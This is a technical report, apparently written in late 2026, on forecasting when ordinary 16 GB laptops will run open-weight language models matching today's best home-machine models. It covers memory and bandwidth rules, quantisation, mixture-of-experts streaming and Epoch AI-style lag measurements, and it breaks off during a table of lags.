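# Forecasting which AI models consumer hardware will be able to run

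## The forecasting question and the terms it needs

Local AI means running an AI model on a computer the user owns instead of sending requests to a company's data centre. Most of these models are large language models, which write text and computer code on request. How good a model a computer can run depends mainly on its memory. An ordinary laptop has 16 GB, the largest gaming graphics card has 32 GB, and a few expensive laptops and small desktops have 128 GB. In December 2026, owners of the expensive machines can run models that write working software and navigate a large code base, while owners of ordinary laptops can run only weaker ones.

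The forecasting question is how long that difference will last, meaning when a commodity machine will run a model as good as the best that a high-end consumer machine runs today. A commodity machine is an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory (8 GB at the low end) and no separate graphics card. A high-end consumer machine is either a PC with one 32 GB graphics card or a laptop or desktop with 128 GB of memory. Qwen3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, is a fair stand-in for the best model a high-end machine runs today. The programmer Willison (2026) describes running it at home in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*. Even compressed, the file he used was 17 GB, more than the entire memory of a 16 GB laptop.

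A similar-sounding but better-known question is how far home machines trail the frontier, meaning the best score that any model, open or closed, has reached by a given date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that one top gaming graphics card could run models matching the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* listed the finding under a heading about "consumer hardware", though few consumers own a flagship card.

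A machine's lag is the time between the frontier reaching some score and a model that runs on that machine reaching it. A commodity machine's lag is therefore the sum of the answers to the two questions, the high-end machine's lag and the further wait until ordinary laptops catch up with it. Suppose, with invented dates, that the best closed model reaches a certain score in January 2026, a model for the 32 GB card reaches it in October 2026, and a model for the 16 GB laptop reaches it in April 2028. The first wait is 9 months and the second is 18, so the laptop's lag is 27 months. The sum is exact only if both waits refer to the same score, so adding Epoch AI's 2025 figure to a wait measured on a different test gives a rough answer at best.

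The blogger solresol describes a longer version of this chain, in which a capability appears first in specialist systems, then in frontier general models, open models, cheap or free models, home graphics cards and finally ordinary office computers. The investor Tunguz estimates the timing of a similar chain. By his account, a laptop can match a frontier model within three to four months, while a phone needed 23 months to match GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The step from laptop to phone therefore takes 19 or 20 months. His chart of the shrinking models uses a single programming test, HumanEval, so the numbers depend on how well that test measures capability.

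It helps to distinguish the two waits because they depend on different things. The first depends partly on how fast the leading companies move. If the frontier stalled for a year, home machines would close in on it even if their hardware didn't improve. The second depends on fitting a fixed level of ability into less memory, and on ordinary laptops getting more memory.

### What a model file is and what happens when a model writes

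A language model is a file or set of files made up almost entirely of parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Model names often include the parameter count, so 27B means 27 billion parameters. Developers usually publish each parameter at 16 bits, or two bytes, so 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB. This is close to the 55.6 GB that Willison (2026) recorded for the published version of Qwen3.6-27B, the predecessor of Qwen3.8 27B.

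To generate text, the model's software first splits the user's text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which multiply them by the parameters. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The chip must read the parameters from memory again for each new token, so speed on home hardware usually depends on memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes the chip can read per second.

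Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer. Willison asked Qwen3.8 27B, at its default setting, to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The model took 21 minutes to write 22,276 tokens of reasoning and a 3,223-token drawing. With reasoning off, it took 137 seconds and drew a worse picture.

A home machine can run a model only if the developer publishes its parameters. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone may download and run. Users can run it offline, keep it permanently and modify it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their best models on their own servers, so home machines cannot run those models, whatever their size. The forecast therefore covers only open-weight models. Licences for open-weight models vary. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Qwen3.8-27B comes under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, while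 companies that earn more than $50 million a year from services or coding assistants built on the larger Qwen3.8-Max must seek a separate licence.

The right to alter a model matters for the forecast because it lets outsiders do part of the development work. DeepReinforce built its Ornith coding models on Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and other groups specialise in making compressed copies. Four techniques or parts recur in this work.

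Quantisation means storing each parameter with fewer bits, usually about 4 instead of 16. This rounding shrinks the file but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Willison tried a quantised version of Qwen3.6-27B that was 16.8 GB, compared with 55.6 GB before quantisation.

A mixture-of-experts model stores many parameters but uses only a selected subset, the active parameters, for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B needs memory for all 397 billion of its parameters but reads only 17 billion to generate each token. A dense model such as Qwen3.8 27B uses all its parameters for every token.

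The context cache (or KV cache) is memory where the software stores intermediate results for the text so far, so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and takes up space in addition to the model file.

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, from September 2024, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of the same size, distilled from its large R1 model, that scored 62%.

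### Three tiers of machine

The commodity laptop is the cheapest tier and the hardest to price, since so many companies make one. The cheapest MacBook Pro is near the upper end, at $1,999 after a $400 increase in June (Tyson, 2026, *RAM crisis bites Apple as unprecedented Mac and iPad price rises arrive*). Many 16 GB Windows laptops sell for less. A current model for this tier is the 9B version of Ornith, from June 2026. Willison (2025) found that an 8B model used between 4 and 5 GB on his laptop, which left enough memory for his other programs, and a 9B model at the same precision needs only slightly more. Machines with 8 GB can run Gemma 4 E2B, a 2.54 GB download that also runs on an iPhone.

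The second tier is a desktop PC with Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of fast memory, according to Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090*. The card cost $1,999 at launch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* found that the cheapest one at Newegg, an American retailer, cost $6,599 on 15 November 2026, for the card alone. Qwen3.8 27B fits on the card with room for the context cache. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models at home, wrote in June that he had used Qwen3.8 27B's predecessor almost daily on an RTX 5090 machine and a Mac, though only for "small mundane tasks".

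Machines in the third tier have 128 GB of unified memory, which the processor and the graphics unit share. Examples are Apple's MacBook Pro with the M5 Max chip and Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop. *Local AI by the gigabyte*, a buying guide by ailocal, put a 128 GB Mac at about £5,500. The guide is undated, but its remark that Apple's memory prices were still falling suggests that it predates the June increases. *Apple's new MacBook Pro tops out at $15K* (James, 2026) gave the price of the most expensive MacBook Pro in November. A 128 GB machine in December probably costs between those two figures.

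These machines have more memory than the graphics card but read it more slowly. Willison got only 15 to 30 tokens a second from Qwen3.8 27B on his two, which he attributed to dense models needing a lot of memory bandwidth. Mixture-of-experts models suit these machines better. In late August, Willison (2026) was running a Qwen model with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, on the Spark, from files of 72.5 and 78.9 GB. "High-end" therefore covers both fast machines with less memory and slower machines with more, and the best model for one kind may not be the best for the other.

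### What a combined benchmark index is

Forecasters need a common measure to say that one model is "as good as" another. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a combined index averages several benchmarks into one number. The most widely quoted index is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The tests include business projects with thousands of source files, physics problems that resemble unsolved ones, and changes to real software.

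The arithmetic is simple. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, gives the category scores of Mistral Large 4 as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. They average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. (The two can drift further apart, because Artificial Analysis freezes one component when it first scores a model.)

A single model can have several scores even within one version. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives that model 20 on version 5.0.2 at the highest reasoning setting, 18 at medium, 16 at low and 10 with reasoning off. A home user who turns reasoning down to save time therefore gets weaker performance than the headline score. Artificial Analysis also tests models through hosted services, so the 20 applies to the hosted model, and the 17 GB home copy may do somewhat worse.

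Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on version 4.1.1 in August 2026 and 20 on a later version, though the model had not changed. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, pointed out that the 52 put it one point behind GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. Version 4.1.1 had nine tests, which the hosting company Qubrid lists. Five have since been removed, and the other four remain only in newer or harder editions.

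Comparing scores from different versions of the index can lead to absurd conclusions. Epoch AI's 2025 data give OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from August 2025, a score of 49 on the version used at the time. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on a later version, which would suggest that home models had lost more than half their ability in a year.

A fixed conversion factor cannot make scores from different versions comparable, because a change of version does not move every model's score by the same amount. In a minor update on 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the models that grade answers. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2's rose by 2.7. Comparing models only on one version would avoid the problem, but only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a version 5.0 total on 2 November. Trends that reach back to 2023 therefore have to use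 older versions or individual tests.

### What the forecast depends on

Whether a machine can run a model of a given quality depends on the number of bits per parameter, the number of parameters a model needs to reach the target score, and the machine's free memory. At today's values, a 16 GB laptop cannot run Qwen3.8 27B. A typical laptop could run a model with the same score if that model were smaller, if its parameters could be rounded more coarsely without harming the answers, or if the laptop had more memory. The following sections cover bits, model size and memory in that order, then combine them to forecast a date.

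## Working out which models fit on a machine and how fast they run

Whether a model will run on a given machine, and how fast, can be estimated in advance. The model fits if it is smaller than the machine's available memory. Its maximum speed in tokens per second is about the memory's bandwidth divided by the amount of data the chip has to read for each token. Most engineering work in local AI is meant to make models fit in less memory or run faster.

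### The memory rule

A model fits if its parameters and its context cache together take up no more than the machine's usable memory, which is what the operating system and other open programs leave free. The parameters take up:

size in GB = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

For Qwen3.8 27B, that comes to 13.5 GB at 4 bits, compared with 54 GB at 16.

Real files are usually bigger than this, because a "4-bit" file is rarely 4 bits throughout. The 17 GB copy that Willison ran averages about 5 bits per parameter. A copy for Nvidia's cards, *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, is 20.59 GB, or about 6 bits per parameter, because its maker left the most sensitive parts and the part that processes images at full precision. Labels are even less reliable at lower bit-widths. *ThinkBit* (2026), a paper on 2-bit models, warns that two models with the same nominal bit-width can differ in size by up to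 50%. The file size in bytes is therefore a more reliable guide than the label.

The context cache is extra. In each layer, the software compares the current token with all the earlier ones. It therefore keeps two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which it uses for the comparison, and a value, which holds the information it passes on. Each layer runs several of these comparisons side by side, in units known as heads. The standard design needs:

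cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Qwen3-8B, a 2025 Alibaba model, is of a size that an ordinary laptop can run. It has 36 layers with 8 key-value heads per layer, and for every token each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, the cache grows by 147,456 bytes per token. A short conversation of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, takes 0.6 GB. A long document of 32,768 tokens takes 4.8 GB, about as much as the model itself at 4 bits.

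Developers have found ways to reduce the memory that long contexts need. JustVugg's *colibri*, the documentation for a program that runs very large models on small machines, reports that GLM-5.2 keeps 576 numbers per token in each layer, where the standard design would keep 32,768. With 78 layers and two bytes per number, 131,072 tokens would need 11.8 GB, compared with about 670 GB for the standard design. JustVugg reports 11.9 GB for the sister model GLM-5.3. Alibaba's recent models, including Qwen3.8 27B, instead replace many of the layers with ones that keep a running state of fixed size. This helps explain how gittensor-model-hub's *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4-RTX5090* can offer the model's full context of 262,144 tokens on a single 32 GB card.

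Usable memory is always less than the advertised amount. AtomicChat's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF*, a set of compressed copies of one large model, recommends a 104 GB file for a 128 GB machine. If the operating system, a browser and other programs take 6 GB on a 16 GB laptop and the context cache takes 1 GB, 9 GB is left for parameters. A 9B model at 4 or 5 bits per parameter fits easily, but a 27B model would have to average 2.7 bits.

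### The speed rule

Because the chip rereads the parameters for every token it writes, memory bandwidth sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ GB read per token

To generate each token with a dense 70B model at 4 bits, a machine reads about 40 GB from memory. The M4 Max, Apple's top laptop chip from late 2024, reads 546 GB per second, so its maximum speed is just under 14 tokens per second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), which traces the best model a 128 GB MacBook Pro could run at five dates, reports an actual speed of 8 to 12. A dense 27B model requires reading about 15 GB per token, so the maximum rises to 36 tokens per second on the M4 Max and 41 on the newer M5 Max, which reads 614 GB per second.

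*Muse-Glimmer-30B-NVFP4A16 (calibrated)* reports measurements of every term in the rule for a dense 29.6B model. The model reads 16.85 GB per token, and the workstation graphics card it ran on has a measured bandwidth of about 1,633 GB per second. Dividing the bandwidth by the data read per token gives a ceiling of 97 tokens a second. The model generated 74.7 tokens a second, or 77% of the ceiling. For dense models, 60% to 90% of the ceiling is a reasonable guess.

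Longer texts also slow a model down, because the chip reads the context cache as well as the parameters for every token. For Qwen3-8B at 32,768 tokens, the cache roughly doubles the data read per token, which roughly halves the maximum speed. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the M4 and M5 Max lose 30 to 50% of their speed once a text passes about 10,000 tokens.

Speculative decoding gets past the ceiling. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those consistent with its own predictions, so one reading of the parameters can yield several tokens. With drafting, the 29.6B model wrote 139.3 tokens a second, well above 97. On an RTX 5090, gittensor-model-hub raised Qwen3.8 27B from 81.6 to 155.8 tokens a second with no change to the output.

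The rule applies only to writing. When a model processes a prompt, one pass over the parameters serves many tokens at once, and speed usually depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic. On a desktop PC, JustVugg measured Qwen3.6-35B-A3B processing a prompt at 123 tokens a second on the main processor and 3,491 on a graphics card. At those rates, a coding assistant reading 50,000 tokens of source code would need almost seven minutes on the processor and 14 seconds on the card. Ordinary laptops have no separate graphics card, so this wait could bother their owners as much as slow writing does.

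### How a mixture of experts separates storage from speed

A dense model's full parameter count affects both how much memory it needs and how fast it runs, because the chip reads every parameter for each token. A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its parameters for each token. Most of its layers contain a large set of parameter blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router, which scores the experts for each token and selects a few. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from April 2026, has 256 experts in each layer and uses 6 of them per token, plus one shared expert that it always uses. All 284 billion of its parameters count towards memory, but only the 13 billion used for each token count towards speed.

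Measurements of different models on the same hardware show that speed depends more on a model's active parameters than on its total size. Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* lists the usual speeds of several models on a desktop with 128 GB of unified memory. The dense Qwen3.5-27B generated 5.4 tokens a second and the dense 9B model 15.1, close to the threefold difference the speed rule predicts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the largest of the three but with only 3 billion active parameters, generated 33.5. In December 2024, EXO Labs' *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster* reported that the 671B mixture-of-experts model ran faster than a dense 70B model on eight linked Mac minis.

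The popular home build of DeepSeek V4 Flash shows how the two rules work together. Its file listing, *DeepSeek V4 Flash DS4 GGUF*, shows that it stores the experts at about 2 bits and the attention layers, shared experts and output layer at 8 bits. *DeepSeek-V4*, a guide by Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, gives the size as 86.7 GB. (*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives 80.8 GB for what is evidently the same build, counting a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes.) The build fits in 128 GB of memory, and its creator, the programmer antirez, considers 96 GB enough.

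The 6 active experts out of 256 have about 6.5 billion parameters, which take up roughly 2 GB at this precision. The other 6.5 billion active parameters are mostly at 8 bits and add about 6.5 GB. The chip reads about 8 GB per token, so an M5 Max can generate at most about 75 tokens a second. If it had to read the entire file for each token, the limit would be 7 tokens a second.

Mixture-of-experts models fall further short of the speed that memory bandwidth allows than dense models do. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token, so the machine reads under 3 GB for each one. An M4 Max could in principle generate almost 200 tokens a second, but it actually generates 40 to 60. With so little to read, the other work in each layer takes up most of the time. JustVugg's program, which predicts a model's speed before the user downloads it, therefore adds a fixed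 time per layer to its bandwidth calculation.

### How quantisation works

Quantisation replaces each parameter with the nearest value from a small set. For example, a model might contain the parameters 0.84, 0.31, −0.50 and 0.05. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, from −8 to 7. The software divides the largest parameter by 7 to get a scale of 0.12, then divides every parameter by that scale and rounds, which gives 7, 3, −4 and 0. When the model runs, the software multiplies these by the scale to get 0.84, 0.36, −0.48 and 0. The file stores four 4-bit whole numbers and one scale instead of four 16-bit numbers.

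A single large value can make this rounding much less accurate. If the same set also contained 8.4, the scale would rise to 1.2, so 0.84 would come back as 1.2 and the other three values as 0. Quantisation tools therefore divide the parameters into small groups, often of 32 or 64, and give each group its own scale. A 16-bit scale for every 32 parameters adds half a bit per parameter, which is one reason 4-bit files are larger than the simple formula gives.

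Grouped scales are worth the extra bits. JustVugg reports in *colibri v1.7.0* that they cut the KL divergence of a 4-bit Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 0.109 to 0.080, compared with one scale per row of parameters. KL divergence measures how far the compressed model's predictions drift from those of a more precise copy, and zero means no drift. JustVugg also attributes looping answers from GLM-5.2 to its older files, which used one scale per row.

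Newer formats also change the spacing between values. Most parameters are close to zero, so evenly spaced values waste precision on large numbers that rarely occur. Four-bit floating-point formats use the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, positive or negative, which are closer together near zero. In MXFP4, an industry standard, 32 parameters share one 8-bit scale, so each parameter takes 4.25 bits in total. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses smaller groups of 16 with more precise scales, and adds another scale for the whole block of parameters. Hivenet, a cloud-computing company, notes that the RTX 5090 can calculate with these 4-bit values directly.

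Mixed builds store different parts of a model at different precisions. Experts make up about 96% of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and each one is active for only a small share of tokens. The remaining 4% processes every token, so errors there affect everything the model writes, and storing it at 8 bits adds only a few gigabytes.

Developers can also round during training, so that the final parameters already work at low precision. DeepSeek trained V4 Flash this way and published its experts in MXFP4. According to Unsloth, a 162 GB copy reproduces the official parameters bit for bit. OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss-120B, so the home copy and the hosted one are the same model. But the format has to match the one used in training. When AtomicChat converted V4 Flash's 8-bit floating-point parts to another 8-bit format with evenly spaced values, the KL divergence rose by 0.219.

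### What quantisation costs

The simplest test counts how often the compressed model and the original agree on the most likely next token. Unsloth measured 96% agreement with the official model for a 155 GB copy of V4 Flash and 78% for the 86.7 GB mixed build. AtomicChat tested a series of sizes and found that agreement fell steadily, from 85% at 118 GB to 84% at 104 GB and 75% at 70 GB. The two sets of numbers are hard to combine because AtomicChat found that the choice of graphics card alone changed the results by 4 to 5%.

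A compressed model's choice of a different token may be harmless, for example if it is a synonym, so scores on real tasks are more informative. At 4 bits the losses are usually small but uneven. *Qwen3-8B-NVFP4* reports that accuracy fell from 91.8% to 86.6% on school-level maths problems, while on short programming problems it went from 63.4% to 65.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. That copy also rounds the model's intermediate results to 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding the parameters alone. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) compared 3-bit and 4-bit versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Scores hardly moved on general tests but fell more on hard reasoning tests, and the losses were larger at 3 bits. Small models, which ordinary laptops depend on, lost the most. At 4 bits, Qwen3-4B lost a large part of its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.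 The compressed models also tended to write longer answers, which offsets some of the gain in speed.

Agents work through a task in many steps and use tools, so they have more chances to go wrong. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarises a study by Dong and colleagues of compressed models on twelve agentic tasks. At 4 bits, the models lost 1 to 3% on planning workflows and calling tools but 10 to 15% on real-world applications. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested coding agents that wrote programs, ran them and revised them based on the results. It used 115 competition problems, leaving out the hardest ones, which no model solved. Four-bit models could keep their overall accuracy while taking different routes to a solution, using tools differently and failing in different ways, so a user who checks only the final score could miss these changes.

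Much more goes wrong at 2 bits. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) found that 2-bit Qwen3 models repeated themselves, put off committing to an answer and ran out of their token allowance, so they could end up no faster than the originals. The 2-bit Qwen3-8B solved only 17.2% of 500 mathematics problems. When the researchers detected the loops and intervened, the score rose to 74.2%, which suggests that much of the model's ability had survived the rounding. But their method also uses 16-bit calculation for some steps, and a laptop that needs the 2-bit copy because it is short of memory has no room for a 16-bit copy.

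Studies can also make 2-bit models look better than they are. *D²Quant* (2026) reports clear gains over earlier 2-bit methods, mostly on perplexity (how well the model predicts ordinary text) and on standard tests of knowledge and common sense. But *ThinkBit* found that perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy barely distinguish 2-bit models whose reasoning scores differ by more than ten points. Willison (2026) describes a developer who got Qwen3.5-397B running on a 48 GB MacBook Pro, then went from 2 bits back to 4 after finding that the 2-bit version could no longer call tools. Still, antirez reports good results from the mixed build of V4 Flash, which keeps the sensitive parts at higher precision and has far more parameters. Larger models may tolerate rounding better. In the tests by Alimaskina and colleagues, the 2-bit Qwen3-32B scored 65.0% before any rescue, nearly four times the score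 of the 8B model.

Quantisation can shrink a model only so far. Going from 16 bits to 4 made files four times smaller, and home users had largely taken that gain by mid-2024. Going from 4 bits to 2 would halve them again, and going to 1 bit, the limit, would halve them once more, with a heavy loss of quality. The growing practice of training at 4 bits also leaves outsiders less to gain from quantising, because, as AtomicChat points out, such a model has no spare precision to give up. The other two ways of closing the gap, fewer parameters and more memory, have no such nearby limit. If developers halve the parameters needed for a given score every year, the model is eight times smaller after three years and sixteen times smaller after four. Laptop makers can also keep adding memory.

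The remaining halving in bits per parameter could still matter a lot for this forecast, since a 27B model must average 2.7 bits to fit on the 16 GB laptop described above. If developers learned to train models at 2 or 3 bits without much loss, as they now do at 4, the catch-up date would come earlier, but only once and by somewhat less than the time it takes model sizes to halve. *ThinkBit*, an early attempt, stores the parameters in each layer at precisions from three possible values up to 3 bits, and selects versions by their reasoning scores.

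### Running models from system memory or disk

Because a mixture-of-experts model uses few of its experts at a time, the rest can wait somewhere slower. The software keeps the parts that every token needs in fast memory, fetches the chosen experts when the router selects them, and holds on to recently used ones in case they come up again. The memory rule then applies only to the part that stays in memory, but the slowest link now limits the speed:

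seconds per token ≥ GB read from disk per token ÷ disk speed in GB per second

The best-known example is JustVugg's program Colibrì. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, reported in July that it ran on 25 GB of memory. The 1.5 TB in the title is the size of GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, at 16 bits per parameter. Colibrì reads a 4-bit version, which was about 370 GB in the early release and is 429 GB in the current one, so the owner still needs a large, fast disk. About 10 GB stays in memory. For each token, the router picks 8 of 256 experts in each of 75 layers, so the program needs 600 experts of about 19 MB each, or about 11 GB in total.

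On the 25 GB laptop where the project began, the model generates 0.05 to 0.1 tokens a second from a cold start. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes between one and a half and three hours. Willison's pelican drawing, which needed about 25,000 tokens of reasoning and code, would take between three and six days.

A bigger machine helps less than expected. Sleeping Robots ran the same model with 128 GB of memory and a disk that read 3 GB per second. Reading the 11 GB needed for each token from that disk would take nearly four seconds, so without any cached experts the limit would be 0.27 tokens a second. Although 60 to 69% of the experts needed were already in memory, the model ran at only 0.28 to 0.42 tokens a second, because the arithmetic now took longer than the disk reads. The fastest setting also skipped the experts with the lowest router scores. Speculative decoding, which speeds up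 models that fit in memory, slowed this one down because each drafted token required reading more experts from the disk.

Speed drops steeply as a model outgrows fast memory. JustVugg ran a range of models on one desktop PC with a 24 GB graphics card, 62 GB of system memory and two fast disks:

| Model and precision | File size | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 4-bit | about 20 GB | 104.8 |
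| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 2-bit | 68 GB | 51.4 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, 2-bit | 106 GB | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.2, 1-bit | 202 GB | about 0.65 |
| Kimi K3, 1-bit | 594 GB | 0.35 |

The first model fits on the card. The second is almost three times the size of the card's memory but runs at about half the speed of the first, with the processor running the experts in system memory and the card running the rest. The other three have to read from disk. Streaming from system memory is a practical way to use a large model today, while streaming from disk mostly suits jobs that can run overnight. The low-precision copies of the largest models have also lost a good deal of quality, so the speeds in the last two rows make those models look more useful than they are.

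On 12 November 2026, the company Edge0 released Edge0-145B, a model built for laptops that combines these methods. It has 145 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion per token. Each group of 64 experts shares two large matrices (tables of parameters), and each expert adds only a small set of its own (Edge0, 2026). The company reports peak memory of 29 GB and more than 80 tokens a second on a laptop. That speed is plausible, because 10 billion parameters at 4 bits take up 5 GB, which limits an M5 Max to about 120 tokens a second.

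The 29 GB memory figure is harder to interpret, because Edge0 also describes an expert library of about 40 GB in system memory and about 48 GB of vocabulary data on the disk. On a MacBook Pro the processor and the graphics unit share one memory, so the 40 GB would count toward the requirement too. The 29 GB probably covers only what the graphics unit holds at one time. KIberblick's *Edge0-145B* (2026), a German news report, notes that Edge0 did not specify the laptop it tested and that the company's own example has 48 GB of memory. A 16 GB laptop falls short whatever the exact requirement is.

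Smaller models can stream on much cheaper machines. *Show HN*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, announced an engine that runs Google's Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, in 2 GB of memory by keeping the experts on disk. The engine wrote 5 to 6 tokens a second on a MacBook Air with 8 GB of memory and 31 to 35 on an M5 MacBook Pro. Edge0 reports 37 tokens a second from its 35B model on an iPhone 18 Pro Max, in about 2.5 GB. The 8 GB laptop can therefore run a model that the memory rule alone would seem to rule out, but at 5 or 6 tokens a second a short answer takes a minute or two, and 25,000 tokens of reasoning take over an hour.

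A dense model runs slowly from disk because the chip needs every parameter for every token. Reading a 17 GB copy of Qwen3.8 27B from a disk at 3 GB per second would take almost six seconds per token. An ordinary laptop can run that model at a useful speed only if the whole file fits in memory. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the same laptop could run one of similar ability at an earlier date, if its owner accepts slower answers.

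## Measuring how far home machines trail the frontier

To measure how far a home machine trails the frontier, a researcher chooses one machine, uses the memory and speed rules to list the open-weight models it can run at each date, and records the best score so far. The lag is the time between that date and the date the frontier first reached that score. The best score so far never falls, because older models remain available when worse ones come out.

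### Epoch AI's study of gaming graphics cards

Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI made the best-known measurement of this lag in August 2025. They took Nvidia's top gaming card of each period, the 24 GB RTX 4090 and then the 32 GB RTX 5090, and worked out the largest model that would fit. They assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, typical of 4-bit files, plus 2 GB for supporting software and 6.6 GB for the context cache of an 8,000-token text. These figures count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, so the 24 GB card has 22.4 GB. A 27B model then needs 13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 22.2 GB. They set the limits at 28B parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40B for the RTX 5090.

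The cache allowance looks too high for short texts and too low for long ones. By the formula in the previous section, Qwen3-8B needs only about 0.6 GB for 8,000 tokens at the precision Epoch assumed, and a 30B model of similar design would need more, but still far less than 6.6 GB. But reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer. Epoch estimated that this would take 15 GB of cache, which would cut the RTX 5090's limit to about 25B. Newer designs with small caches have eased this problem.

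The study compared models on four measures: GPQA Diamond, the hard science test; MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten answer choices per question; the Intelligence Index; and the ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For each measure, the researchers fitted one straight line to the best home models' scores over time and another to the frontier's, and measured the lag as the average time between the lines. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on the Intelligence Index and 12.4 on LMArena, which Epoch summarised as 6 to 12 months. At the time, the Intelligence Index included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the three shorter lags are not independent. On LMArena, the gap was closing, with home models gaining 125 points a year and the frontier 80.

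Epoch's table of scores can be used to check the lag for a single pair of models. The best home model in the table, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, came out on 29 July 2025 and scored 53 on the version of the index in use at the time. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 on 5 December 2024, 7.8 months earlier. The first model in the table to reach 53 was OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, which came out on 30 January 2025 and scored 55. By the strict definition the lag is therefore 5.9 months, so a one-point difference on the index changes the lag by almost two months. On the other three measures, o1 was the first to match the Qwen model, so the lag is 7.8 months on all of them, including LMArena, where the average lag was far longer.

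The method has some known biases. Epoch counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory, which disadvantages mixture-of-experts models because they can run partly from system memory. It took scores from Artificial Analysis where possible and otherwise from its own tests or the developers, whose numbers tend to be slightly higher. It excluded some promising models because they had no scores. Epoch also expected the real-world lag to be somewhat longer than the measured one, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

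### Extending the measurement to late 2026

Epoch AI has kept measuring how far open-weight models of any size trail the frontier, but *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject up to late October 2026, has no update of the graphics-card study. Extending that study requires several versions of the Intelligence Index, because no version covers the whole period. This is less of a problem for lags than for scores, because the two models in a pair only need scores on the same version, and the lag between them is measured in months, which are comparable across versions.

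Version 4.0 allows two comparisons for spring 2026. Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, the same as GPT-5 at its medium setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). Its successor, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 46 in April. The frontier had passed 46 by November 2025 at the latest, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 48 according to a report on the launch of version 4.0 by the technology news site The Decoder.

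Qwen3.8 27B needs an extra step, because its 52 is on version 4.1.1. In June, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, dated the frontier on version 4.1 and found that GPT-5.4, from 5 March 2026, was the first closed model to match GLM-5.2's score of 51. On version 4.1.1, GLM-5.2 had 53, one point more than Qwen3.8 27B. The Qwen model was therefore worth about 50 on version 4.1, and GPT-5.4 is the best match. (A closed model from February may also have reached 50, which would add up to a month.)

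| Home model for a 32 GB card | Score (index version) | Frontier model that had reached it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 32B, January 2025 | 41 (mid-2025) | o1-mini, September 2024 | 4.3 months |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, July 2025 | 53 (mid-2025) | o3-mini, January 2025 | 5.9 months |
| Qwen3.5 27B, February 2026 | 42 (4.0) | GPT-5, August 2025 | at least 6.6 months |
| Qwen3.6 27B, April 2026 | 46 (4.0) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | at least 5.1 months |
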